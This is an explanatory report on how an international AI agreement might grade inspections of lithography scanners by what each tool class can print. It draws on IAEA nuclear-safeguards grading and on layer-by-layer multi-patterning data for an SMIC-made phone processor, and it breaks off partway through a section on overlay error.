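# Graded inspection of EUV, immersion DUV and older lithography tools

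## Why inspect lithography tools, and why not all of them equally?

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon. The machine that does it, a scanner, projects the pattern with light, and its optics largely determine how small the parts of a chip can be. Only some scanners are good enough to print AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. No international body inspects scanners today. If governments agreed to limit advanced AI and wanted to check one another's chip production, they could use graded inspection, in which inspectors would often visit the scanners that matter most for accelerators and seldom visit the rest. For the oldest machines, inspectors might rely on what the owners report.

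### What a scanner does

Chip factories (fabs) build circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it. A scanner then sends light through or off a mask that carries the layer's pattern, shrinks the image and exposes the wafer one small field at a time. A developer washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch or treat the material the film no longer covers. An advanced processor needs dozens of these rounds, and each layer has to line up with the ones below it. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay.

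A chip's transistors and lowest wires need the sharpest image a fab can produce, while the thick wires near the top are many times coarser. Scanners are expensive, so fabs don't use the best one where a cheaper one will do, and a single wafer of accelerators passes through several classes of machine. A leading-edge fab therefore also owns many older scanners, similar to those in a plant that makes chips for washing machines.

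The light a scanner uses does most to separate the classes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools work at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). Deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools work at 193 or 248 nm, and engineers name them after the gas mixtures in their lasers, ArF and KrF. The oldest class still in wide use, i-line, has a 365 nm mercury lamp, and the trade often counts it with DUV. The smallest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

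$$\text{half-pitch} = k_1 \times \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of lines. The wavelength is λ. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ stands for everything else, such as the quality of the photoresist and tricks with the mask. It cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a demanding but workable value for mass production. At 0.3 the classes come out like this:

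| Tool class | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, newest optics ("High-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | about 7 nm |
| EUV, standard optics | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 0.93 | about 62 nm |
| KrF | 248 nm | 0.93 | about 80 nm |
| i-line | 365 nm | 0.65 | about 170 nm |

The EUV apertures come from ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV tools. The other apertures are typical of the best machines in each class. Many working scanners have smaller ones, and a KrF tool with an aperture of 0.80, for example, resolves about 93 nm. Immersion and dry ArF tools use the same type of laser, but the immersion tool keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which lets its aperture exceed 1, the limit in air.

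Published resolution figures do not always match this arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives 13 nm for standard EUV, close to the table, but 30 nm for DUV. No immersion scanner reaches 30 nm in one exposure, since the formula gives 36 nm even at a k₁ of 0.25, so the DUV figure only makes sense if it counts several exposures.

The half-pitches also don't match the numbers in names such as "7 nm process", which are trade labels for a generation of chips and stopped corresponding to any measured length long ago. Immersion scanners print chips of the 28 nm generation in single exposures, and fabs use them to reach 7 nm by multi-patterning, which splits one fine layer over several exposures. According to TrendForce (2025), a market-research firm, the cost and the loss of working chips become increasingly hard to bear below 7 nm.

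People who follow the industry closely treat immersion as a class of its own, although single-exposure resolution alone would put EUV in one group and everything else in another. In the table, standard EUV prints lines about three and a half times finer than immersion, while immersion prints lines less than one and a half times finer than dry ArF. Those figures leave out multi-patterning, which lets immersion tools print finer features than a single exposure can. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses two milestones for China: immersion tools capable of 7 nm chips, and EUV tools capable of 5 nm chips.

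### Why look at the machines at all

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with hardware because it is physical. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), argues that governments can put verifiable controls on chips far more easily than on data or algorithms. But chips are small and numerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of those to the company that owns them, but could place only 15% in identified facilities.

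There are fewer companies further up the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten list one firm, TSMC of Taiwan, that makes almost all advanced logic chips, three that make high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor in an accelerator), and one supplier of EUV tools. Inspectors therefore have far fewer places to visit if they want to know how many accelerators a country could make next year than if they want to find last year's accelerators.

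Scanners also last a long time. An AI chip is useful for a few years, but chipmaking equipment can go on producing chips for many more. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is stricter about the equipment than about chips. The drafters worry about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a supply chain under its protection and then leaves.

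Counting machines also helps an inspector check a fab's reported output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the presence of EUV machines shows roughly what kind of chips a plant can make, and that its floor area or number of lithography machines puts an upper limit on how many. For example, ASML rates its NXE:3800E, the current standard EUV model, at 230 wafers an hour, or 5,520 exposures a day if it never stopped. If a processor needed 20 EUV exposures on each wafer, a round number used here for illustration, one machine could finish at most 276 wafers a day. Ten machines could finish at most 2,760, so an inspector would have reason to question a fab with ten machines that reported 4,000.

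That ceiling can change, though. ASML's previous standard EUV model ran at 160 wafers an hour, and ASML's *Financial performance*, from the same annual report, mentions a significant number of upgrades in 2025 to NXE:3800E machines already in customers' fabs. A scanner can get faster without being moved, so an inspector would have to record its configuration as well as its serial number. The ceiling also covers all the fab's products together, including phone processors, which go through the same machines.

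A fair argument against putting much effort into inspecting scanners is that it does nothing about the millions of accelerators already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that the search for hidden chips fails earliest as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They say nobody can currently build a secret fab for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex, and that this is likely to hold for some years. They see tracking chipmaking equipment as a way to strengthen controls on fabs later, when less computing is enough to do harm.

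That is a stronger reason to keep the scheme cheap than to delay it. The scanners that fabs install now will still be running when secret fabs become a real worry, and a register is much easier to start while ASML still knows where it recently delivered them.

### How many there are

ASML sold 48 EUV systems and 279 DUV systems (including i-line tools) in 2025, compared with 44 and 374 in 2024. EUV's share of its scanner sales therefore rose from about 11% to 15%. Four of the EUV systems sold in 2025 were High-NA machines, up from two. ASML's headline figure of 535 systems sold in 2025 also includes measuring and inspection equipment. DUV sales fell because ASML sold fewer of the older dry ArF, KrF and i-line tools, while revenue from immersion tools rose.

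ASML's sales chapter counts all DUV machines together. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion systems in a typical year and has an estimated 98.7% of the immersion market. If 2025 was typical, around 150 of the 279 DUV systems sold that year belonged to the older classes. EUV, however, brought in two-thirds of ASML's revenue from system sales in the first quarter of 2026, when the company sold 67 new and 12 refurbished systems, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

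These counts leave out Nikon and Canon, ASML's two established competitors. Since ASML has the whole EUV market and nearly all of immersion, almost everything they sell must be in the older classes, so including them would further raise the share of tools that are of little use for accelerators. Chinese firms are trying to enter the immersion market. Tom's Hardware discusses a report of five machines, about 3.8% of ASML's usual yearly number, but the companies involved have not confirmed it and nobody has shown the tool in public.

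The installed base, the number of scanners at work worldwide, is harder to establish. There seems to be no free public estimate that covers all makers and breaks the total down by class. Even TechInsights' *Substrate Processing Equipment Installed Base* (2026), which includes lithography, estimates these numbers by combining historical data with econometric modelling and industry interviews.

ASML's sales in 2024 and 2025 imply a minimum of 92 EUV and 653 DUV systems, a ratio of about one to seven. DUV's share of all working machines must be considerably larger, because ASML shipped its first EUV system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018 but has sold scanners since 1984, and the refurbished sales show that old machines find second owners. An inspectorate would have to begin with declarations from owners and makers, because no ready-made list of machines exists.

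Suppose an inspectorate had 1,000 person-days a year and only the 745 scanners in the two-year figures to inspect. A person-day is one inspector at a site for one day. Equal shares would give each machine about a day and a third, so the EUV tools would get 123 person-days in total and the DUV tools 877. If the inspectorate instead gave half its time to EUV, each EUV machine would get more than five days a year and each DUV machine about three-quarters of a day. With the full stock of old scanners added, equal shares would leave EUV with a very small part of the total.

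Inspectors would in practice visit fabs, and a leading-edge fab holds scanners of every class, so inspecting the older ones there would add almost no expense. The expense would come from the many plants that have only older tools. Equal treatment has the advantages that nobody has to predict which tools will matter and no country can complain that the rules single it out. But it would send most of the inspectors to plants that cannot make accelerators, where owners would have to reveal trade secrets for very little gain in anyone's confidence.

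### What people have proposed so far

The idea that states should report their chipmaking machines goes back at least to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which works through a hypothetical agreement in which each state regularly tells an international organisation the locations of its cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. Wasil and colleagues went further a year later and described periodic or continuous visits to fabs, in which inspectors estimate output and take sample chips from the line to check for the safeguards an agreement requires. They foresaw that a state might evade these inspections by hiding part of its manufacturing capability.

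Scher and Thiergart (2024) later proposed, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that inspectors on such visits check that new chips carry the agreed on-chip measures, that a fab's capacity matches its owner's claims, and that nobody is making chips without authorisation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds surveillance for new fabs under construction, limits on access to EUV machines and silicon wafers, and ways of confirming by satellite or from electricity use that a fab has shut down.

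Article VI of the MIRI draft is the most developed text. A technical body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or could make AI chips, from the fabrication of logic and memory through testing and packaging, and production would stop wherever monitoring proved impossible. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written. Its notes suggest starting with memory, logic and the steps after them, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. This gives a rough order of priority, but the notes include no inspection frequencies and do not mention the other classes of scanner.

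Other fields already grade inspections by risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives more attention to nuclear material that is closer to being usable in a weapon. Wasil and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sorts chemicals into three schedules by threat and varies the length and intensity of its inspections with the perceived risk. AI proposals apply this grading to chips. Under Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft, the technical body would verify clusters of AI chips differently according to how likely they are to run AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. These criteria can conflict, since a military data centre might well run AI but would still give foreign inspectors less physical access. The drafters concede that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if parties saw it as unfair, and this objection would apply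 equally to scanners.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* how to check whether someone has tampered with a chip between its design and the end of the production line. They argue for tiers of assurance, with the most checking on the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. The principle also applies easily to production capacity, although they use it to grade chips.

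None of these proposals sorts lithography tools into classes and gives each class its own level of inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international agreements in July 2026 and found fab inspections in three of them (Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart). The survey's categories don't cover the grading of lithography tools either. Such a scheme may exist outside this literature.

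The nearest thing is in the transfer rules of the MIRI draft. Equipment for making AI chips could move between member states only if the governing council, initially the United States and China, agreed unanimously. Equipment for making other chips of the 28 nm generation or finer could move freely among members and would need authorisation only when it went to non-members. Equipment that serves only older processes falls outside the rules. These three levels of strictness depend on the chip being made, not on the tool. Read literally, the rules put an i-line scanner that prints the coarse layers of an accelerator in the strictest group, but let an EUV scanner in a fab that makes only phone processors cross borders between members without anyone's approval. This can hardly be the intent, since the draft names EUV machines as a key input to monitor, and its promised annex might fix the problem.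 But a scanner can switch from phone chips to accelerators with a change of masks, so a rule based only on its current product will keep putting it in the wrong group.

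## How does the IAEA decide what gets more inspection?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has graded its inspections for more than fifty years. It grades nuclear material mainly by what someone could turn it into, and much less by how its owner uses it now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections used to check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each country signs its own agreement with the IAEA, but the agreements are very similar because they follow a 1972 IAEA model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153).

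Paragraph 6 sets out the principle of grading. To keep safeguards cost-effective, the IAEA should concentrate its checks on the stages of the nuclear industry that involve material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made". It should check other nuclear material as little as it can without hampering safeguards. The rest of the grading uses numbers to define "readily".

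### Which materials are close to a weapon

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) classes uranium with less than 20% U-235 as low-enriched and uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%. Plutonium, the other main weapon material, is very rare in nature, but every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some as it runs.

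The glossary sorts nuclear material into two groups. Direct-use material can go into a weapon without being enriched further or converted into another element in a reactor. It includes highly enriched uranium, nearly all plutonium and uranium-233. Indirect-use material is everything else, such as natural uranium, low-enriched uranium and thorium. The IAEA also distinguishes direct-use material in spent reactor fuel from material that has never been in a reactor. The plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with fission products, so extracting it takes extra time and effort.

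Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, defines the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The agreement does not quantify "timely" or "significant", so the IAEA had to set figures for both.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. It includes material unavoidably lost in making the weapon, so it is larger than the amount in the finished device. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The timeliness goal is the maximum time the IAEA aims to take to detect that a significant quantity is missing.

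| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| Oxides and other compounds of either, never in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| Either material in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 1–3 months | three months |
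| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | one year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | one year |

The uranium figures count only the U-235 in the material, so the total weights of uranium differ more than the figures in the table. At 90% enrichment, 25 kg of U-235 comes in about 28 kg of uranium, which one person could carry in two trips, while 75 kg of U-235 at 4% enrichment comes in 1,875 kg of uranium.

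According to the IAEA (1985) booklet on safeguards at nuclear plants, numbers such as the timeliness goals could not be derived from physics alone, and the Agency chose reasonable values by "technico-political judgement and consensus". The booklet gives the shortest goal as up to four weeks, for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, and the longest as twelve months, for low-enriched and natural uranium. The goal for spent fuel is three months, which matches the upper end of its conversion time.

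For plutonium metal, the monthly inspection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that removed 8 kg the day after an inspection could finish weapon parts in ten days, more than two weeks before the next monthly check. The conversion times are for a state that has already built and tested every other component and has the workshops ready, and they exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device. Even so, the monthly goal is a compromise. The 1985 booklet describes timeliness goals as detection times adapted to conditions at each plant and to the IAEA's resources. It argues that falling short of the ideal is not a failure, because a less demanding inspection still has some chance of catching a diversion.

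### A common unit for unlike materials

Inspectors also need a way to compare a plant full of low-enriched uranium with one that handles plutonium. For this the IAEA uses a special unit, the effective kilogram. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is

$$E = W \times e^2$$

where W is the weight of uranium in kilograms and e is the enrichment written as a fraction. A tonne of uranium at 4% therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.04, or 1.6 effective kilograms. Natural uranium counts at one ten-thousandth of its weight, and thorium and the most depleted uranium at half that.

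Because the unit squares the enrichment, 75 kg of U-235 counts as 3 effective kilograms in uranium enriched to 4% and as 67.5 in uranium enriched to 90%. A unit that measured only U-235 content would count both the same. Dilution lowers the count both because each kilogram of uranium contains less U-235 and because that U-235 is further from being usable.

The unit decides first of all who gets hardly any inspection. Under paragraph 79, a site whose stock and yearly flow are both no more than five effective kilograms may receive at most one routine inspection a year. The same five effective kilograms can be very different things:

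| Material | Weight equal to 5 effective kg | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 5 kg | 0.6 |
| Uranium at 90% | 6.2 kg | 0.2 |
| Uranium at 4% | 3,125 kg | 1.7 |
| Natural uranium | 50 tonnes | 5 |

An owner of 50 tonnes of natural uranium, nominally enough for five weapons, can stay in the lightest class, while an owner of 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity, cannot. This is consistent with the timeliness goals, since the IAEA aims to inspect natural uranium only once a year.

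A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from inspection. Paragraph 37 of the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements* sets the limits at 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium, and 1 kg of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium. The natural uranium limit is one significant quantity, and the plutonium limit is an eighth of one. A state with very little nuclear material can also sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine obligations.

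### The ceilings

Paragraph 78 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep the number, intensity, duration and timing of routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Paragraph 80 caps the yearly inspection effort at every site with more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material. This effort is counted in person-days of at most eight hours, and 300 person-days make a person-year.

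| Site | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any site with up to 5 effective kg | one inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 person-days |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, or 450 if that is more |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. The model agreement gives the fixed amounts in person-years, with one-sixth for reactors and stores, a minimum of one and a half for plutonium plants, and one-third (100 person-days) for other plants.

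For example, a plant that processes 400 kg of plutonium a year has an E of 400. The square root of 400 is 20, so the ceiling is 30 × 20 = 600 person-days, enough for two inspectors to spend 300 days each on site.

A fuel plant that processes 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4% has an E of 500,000 × 0.0016 = 800, so its ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 person-days. That is 30% lower than the plutonium plant's ceiling, even though the uranium plant handles 1,250 times as much metal and its U-235 amounts to 267 significant quantities, against 50 at the plutonium plant. The IAEA may spend up to 12 person-days a year on each significant quantity at the plutonium plant and about 1.6 at the uranium plant.

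The effective kilogram accounts for only part of this. It converts the uranium plant's 500 tonnes to 800 effective kilograms, still twice the figure for the plutonium plant. Under the plutonium formula, the uranium plant's ceiling would be about 850. A separate, more lenient formula for plants that never handle material enriched above 5% lowers it to 420. The formula is more lenient because of conversion time. Someone who stole from the uranium plant would still have to enrich the material, which would take months and a second plant, giving inspectors longer to notice.

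The minimum of 450 person-days widens the gap at small plants. The square-root formula gives less than 450 until a plant has 225 effective kilograms, so a site with 6 kg of plutonium has the same ceiling as one with 200 kg, and a higher one than the 500-tonne uranium plant. The uranium formula rises in a straight line while the square root flattens out, so uranium plants have the higher ceiling above about 5,100 effective kilograms, or roughly 3,200 tonnes of uranium at 4%.

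INFCIRC/153 does not explain the form of these formulas. A square root makes sense if inspectors check samples, because a stock four times as large does not need four times as many measurements to give the same confidence.

If the owner of those 400 kg of plutonium locked them in a sealed store, the inspection ceiling would fall from 600 person-days to 50. The material would be just as dangerous and its conversion time would not change, but nobody would be cutting, dissolving or mixing it, so an inspector could rely largely on the seal. The amount of inspection therefore depends on both the material and what people at the site can do with it.

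Paragraph 80 also seems to let the IAEA divide inspection time unevenly among a country's reactors and stores. It sets the maximum total at 50 person-days for each one, so a state with ten reactors would have to accept up to 500 person-days. The 2022 glossary describes the figure more simply, as a limit of 50 person-days for each site.

### From a ceiling to a year's work

The ceilings set only the maximum inspection effort. Paragraph 81 lists what the IAEA should consider when deciding how much inspection a site actually gets, including the form of the material and how easily someone could get at it, the quality of the state's accounting, the overall features of its nuclear industry, the extent of its nuclear trade with other countries, and advances in inspection technique. A state that keeps accurate books and reports promptly should get less inspection.

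According to the IAEA's glossary, the agency and the state estimate how much inspection each plant will need if it runs as designed, and record this in the detailed arrangements under their agreement. The agency then makes a second, usually lower estimate for the coming year that accounts for things like long shutdowns. To assign staff, it adds up these second estimates for all plants and adjusts the total for the number of inspectors it has.

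The IAEA sets the frequency and intensity of inspections separately. Frequency follows the timeliness goals, while intensity is how thoroughly inspectors check on each visit. The glossary lists three common levels for random checks, designed to give a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the chosen size. Inspectors might count every fresh fuel assembly at a reactor but measure only enough of them to have a 50% chance of finding one with a large part of its material missing. The real chance can be lower because an instrument may fail to recognise a faulty item.

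Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA wrote these settings into its Safeguards Criteria, which fixed the checks and their frequency for each type of plant according to the kind and amount of material there. The Criteria assumed that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon. The 1985 booklet compares this approach to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. The IAEA has since moved to plans for each country as a whole, partly because it had missed Iraq's undeclared programme, but those plans still use the significant quantity as their measure.

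The notice period also varies. Under paragraph 83, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice at most other sites. Paragraph 84 lets it choose a portion of its routine inspections at random and carry them out without notice.

Paragraph 82 provides for consultation if a state thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular plants. The drafters evidently expected complaints, but they did not give the state a veto. A graded scheme for scanners would need a similar provision. The ceilings also help make the burden acceptable, because a plant owner can calculate in advance the most routine inspection the plant will face. They do not cover special inspections or the wider access that a state grants if it accepts an Additional Protocol.

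### Reactors, stores, fuel plants and enrichment plants

How inspectors use their person-days depends heavily on whether the nuclear material comes in separate items. Most reactors and fuel stores are what the IAEA calls item facilities, where the material stays inside fuel assemblies or containers that nobody opens on site. Inspectors count the items, check their identity, measure them from the outside and look for signs of tampering. Seals and cameras monitor the items between visits. Counting is quick and has no measurement error, which largely explains why 50 person-days is enough.

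Counting fuel assemblies cannot detect every violation at a reactor. An operator could put undeclared uranium into the core, leave it there until some of it became plutonium, and remove it while every declared fuel assembly stayed in place. The IAEA calls this misuse and distinguishes it from diversion of declared material. Its inspection goals for reactors therefore include detecting plutonium that the operator might have made in secret.

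Fuel plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, are bulk facilities. They handle powders, pellets, liquids and gases, and someone could take a little from each batch. Inspectors measure what goes in, what comes out and what remains, but the amounts never match exactly. The difference, which the IAEA calls material unaccounted for, may come from measurement error, residue stuck in the pipes or theft.

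Measurement uncertainty grows with the amount of material a plant handles. If a plant could measure its yearly flow to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 4 kg for 400 kg of plutonium, or half a significant quantity. For 8,000 kg it would be 80 kg, enough for ten weapons, and material accounting alone could not rule out a diversion. In 1985 the IAEA thought it could still aim to detect one significant quantity or less at most of the bulk plants then running. For plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the person-day limits are high enough for continuous inspection. Even the lowest limit, 450 person-days a year, would allow one inspector to be on site every day.

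A state could also cheat at fuel plants by borrowing material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection. The IAEA can counter this by inspecting both plants at the same time, or by using short-notice random inspections, which it developed specially for fuel plants. The operator regularly files operating data in a secure electronic mailbox, almost as events happen, and inspectors arrive on a random date with little warning to check the plant against the data. Because the operator must file the data without knowing when inspectors will come, a false entry is risky on any day, even though inspectors visit on few days.

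At an enrichment plant, the IAEA monitors the machines as well as the material. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium to 4% for reactor fuel has the basic equipment to make weapon material if its operators rearrange the piping or feed the product through again. At plants with a declared enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA uses limited frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. They are trying to detect the loss of a significant quantity of uranium, or the production of a significant quantity at a higher enrichment than the operator declared. The procedure also has to protect the centrifuge design, which is both a commercial secret and a proliferation risk.

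The ceilings do not reflect this difference. An enrichment plant that produces 500 tonnes of uranium a year at 4% has the same limit of 420 person-days as a fuel plant that handles the same tonnage but cannot enrich uranium. Both fall under the formula for plants without plutonium or uranium above 5%, which does not account for a plant's capacity to enrich beyond that level.

### Weighing material and grading machines

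The 1985 booklet describes the main object of INFCIRC/153 safeguards as nuclear material rather than nuclear facilities, and every number in the IAEA's scheme, from the significant quantity to the 600 person-days, is based on a weight of nuclear material. A scanner is much more like a centrifuge than a stock of uranium. An inspector would need to know how finely it can print and how many wafers it can expose, rather than how much it weighs.

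If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store is 8 kg short until the thief puts it back or disguises the loss, which is why INFCIRC/153 treats material accounting as a measure of fundamental importance. A fab, however, could spend a month making forbidden accelerators and still have all its scanners on inspection day, so a complete and accurate register of machines would show nothing wrong. The offence would be misuse, as with the secret uranium in the reactor, and inspectors would need evidence of how the machines had been used.

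Quantity and time are also hard to separate for lithography tools. The IAEA can set a significant quantity first and a timeliness goal afterwards because 8 kg of stolen plutonium does not grow over time, whereas a scanner keeps producing wafers. The EUV machine from the earlier example could finish at most 276 wafers a day, or about 8,300 in 30 days and 100,000 in a year. Once the parties had agreed how many wafers would count as a serious violation, the speed and number of the machines would largely determine how long inspectors could safely wait between visits.

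There is also a difference in the other direction. Indirect-use uranium can become weapon material after enough work, so the IAEA never completely ignores it, whereas no amount of work will turn an i-line scanner into an EUV one. The comparison is closer for immersion tools, because multi-patterning lets them print finer features.

IAEA practice offers some precedents for grading capacity. INFCIRC/153 defines a plant's yearly throughput as the material it would send out at nominal capacity, so an owner cannot lower the inspection limit by running the plant slowly. The glossary also lists maximum potential annual production among the quantities that can set this limit.

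The clearest precedent is INFCIRC/66, a set of rules from the 1960s that a few agreements still follow. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints them. The rules can cover equipment and whole facilities that one country supplies to another, along with any nuclear material those facilities produce. They also contain exemptions based on capacity. Plutonium is exempt if it comes from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams of it a year. At that rate, a reactor would take 80 years to make a significant quantity. Reactors of less than 3 megawatts of heat are also exempt, as long as the exempt reactors in one country do not exceed 6 megawatts together. This combined limit stops a state from avoiding safeguards by building many small reactors.

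Scanner makers already publish the equivalent of nominal capacity, in wafers an hour. But the fastest KrF scanners expose more wafers an hour than any EUV tool, so a scheme that counted only wafers would send inspectors to the wrong machines. The IAEA's formula for uranium multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so enrichment counts for more than weight. A formula for scanners would need a similar term for what each machine can print.

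## Which lithography tools can make AI accelerators?

An AI accelerator is several chips in one package. A logic die does the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply it with data, and the package wires them together. All of these parts are made with lithography, but some need much finer features than others. An inspectorate would have to know which tool each part requires before it could weigh scanners by what they can print.

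### The layers of a logic die

Some of the most detailed public measurements of a chip made without EUV come from a phone processor, Huawei's Kirin 9030. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes it with a process it calls N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, report what the research firm SemiAnalysis found when it cut one open. They give the pitch of each wiring layer, which is twice the half-pitch. Putting those numbers into the resolution formula gives the oldest class of tool that could print each layer in a single exposure:

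| Layer, from the silicon upwards | Pitch | Half-pitch | Oldest tool for a single exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 nm | 16 nm | standard EUV |
| Wiring layer M0 | 32.5 nm | 16 nm | standard EUV |
| M1 to M3 | 38–44 nm | 19–22 nm | standard EUV |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | about 40 nm | immersion DUV |
| M7 to M11 | 128–148 nm | 64–74 nm | dry ArF |
| M12 and M13 | 1,920 and 4,600 nm | 960 and 2,300 nm | i-line |

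The last column is calculated, and SMIC may use better tools than the minimum. But SMIC has no EUV machines, because the Netherlands has blocked their export to China since 2019. It has to use immersion tools for the first three rows, with several steps for each layer.

Besides the wiring, fabs print many layers that mark where to implant ions in the silicon, and a good share of those are coarse enough for KrF or i-line. ASML says that DUV tools as a group print most of the layers in microchips.

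ASML expects its newest EUV machines, the High-NA version, to start supporting high-volume manufacturing in 2027, so the accelerators on sale today don't depend on them.

### How multi-patterning works

Immersion tools cannot print a 32 nm pitch in a single exposure, since even at the lowest possible k₁ the smallest pitch they can print this way is about 72 nm. Multi-patterning can produce smaller pitches in one of two ways.

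The simpler way is litho-etch-litho-etch. The fab splits a dense set of lines between two masks, each carrying every second line. It prints the first mask and etches those lines into a hard film on the wafer. Then it coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, prints the second mask with its lines in the gaps, and etches again. The finished pattern has half the pitch of either mask. Splitting the lines between three masks would give a third of each mask's pitch.

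The other way, self-aligned double patterning (SADP), uses a thin film to do the work of the second mask:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the pitch the fab wants. These lines are temporary, and engineers call them mandrels.
2. A machine deposits an even film over everything, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etch removes the film from flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides.
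4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two thin walls of film, called spacers, now stand where there was one line.
5. The fab etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) uses those spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4, which divides the original pitch by four. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC makes the fins of the Kirin 9030 this way, starting from mandrels 128 nm apart. They infer that SMIC also uses SAQP for the M0 metal layer, and SADP for M1 and M2.

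The finest layers start from the easiest exposures. M0 starts as a 130 nm pitch pattern, which an immersion scanner can print at a comfortable k₁ of about 0.45. M1 starts at 76 nm, where k₁ is about 0.27, close to the minimum of 0.25. Ahmad and Wagner expect that M1 and M2 will probably have to move to SAQP as well if SMIC shrinks the next process much further.

A drawback of spacers is that they form closed loops around the mandrels and can only make long parallel lines, whereas a circuit needs lines that stop in particular places. The fab has to cut the lines with further masks, and the cuts are small and need to land accurately. A forum post on SemiWiki, a site for chip engineers, suggests that one SAQP exposure and three cut masks, or four exposures in total, might be enough for a metal layer on SMIC's N+3. "Quadruple" in SAQP refers to the density of the lines, so the number of exposures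 can't be worked out from the name.

### Why every added exposure hurts

Multi-patterning makes overlay matter within a layer as well as between layers. Tom's Hardware gives an overlay of 1.3 nm for the NXT:2100i, one of ASML's best immersion tools. If two masks are each misaligned by about 1.3 nm and the errors are independent, the typical error between their lines is 1.3 × √2, or about 1.8 nm, which is about 11% of a 16 nm gap. One gap becomes too narrow, which may cause a short circuit, and the next becomes too wide.

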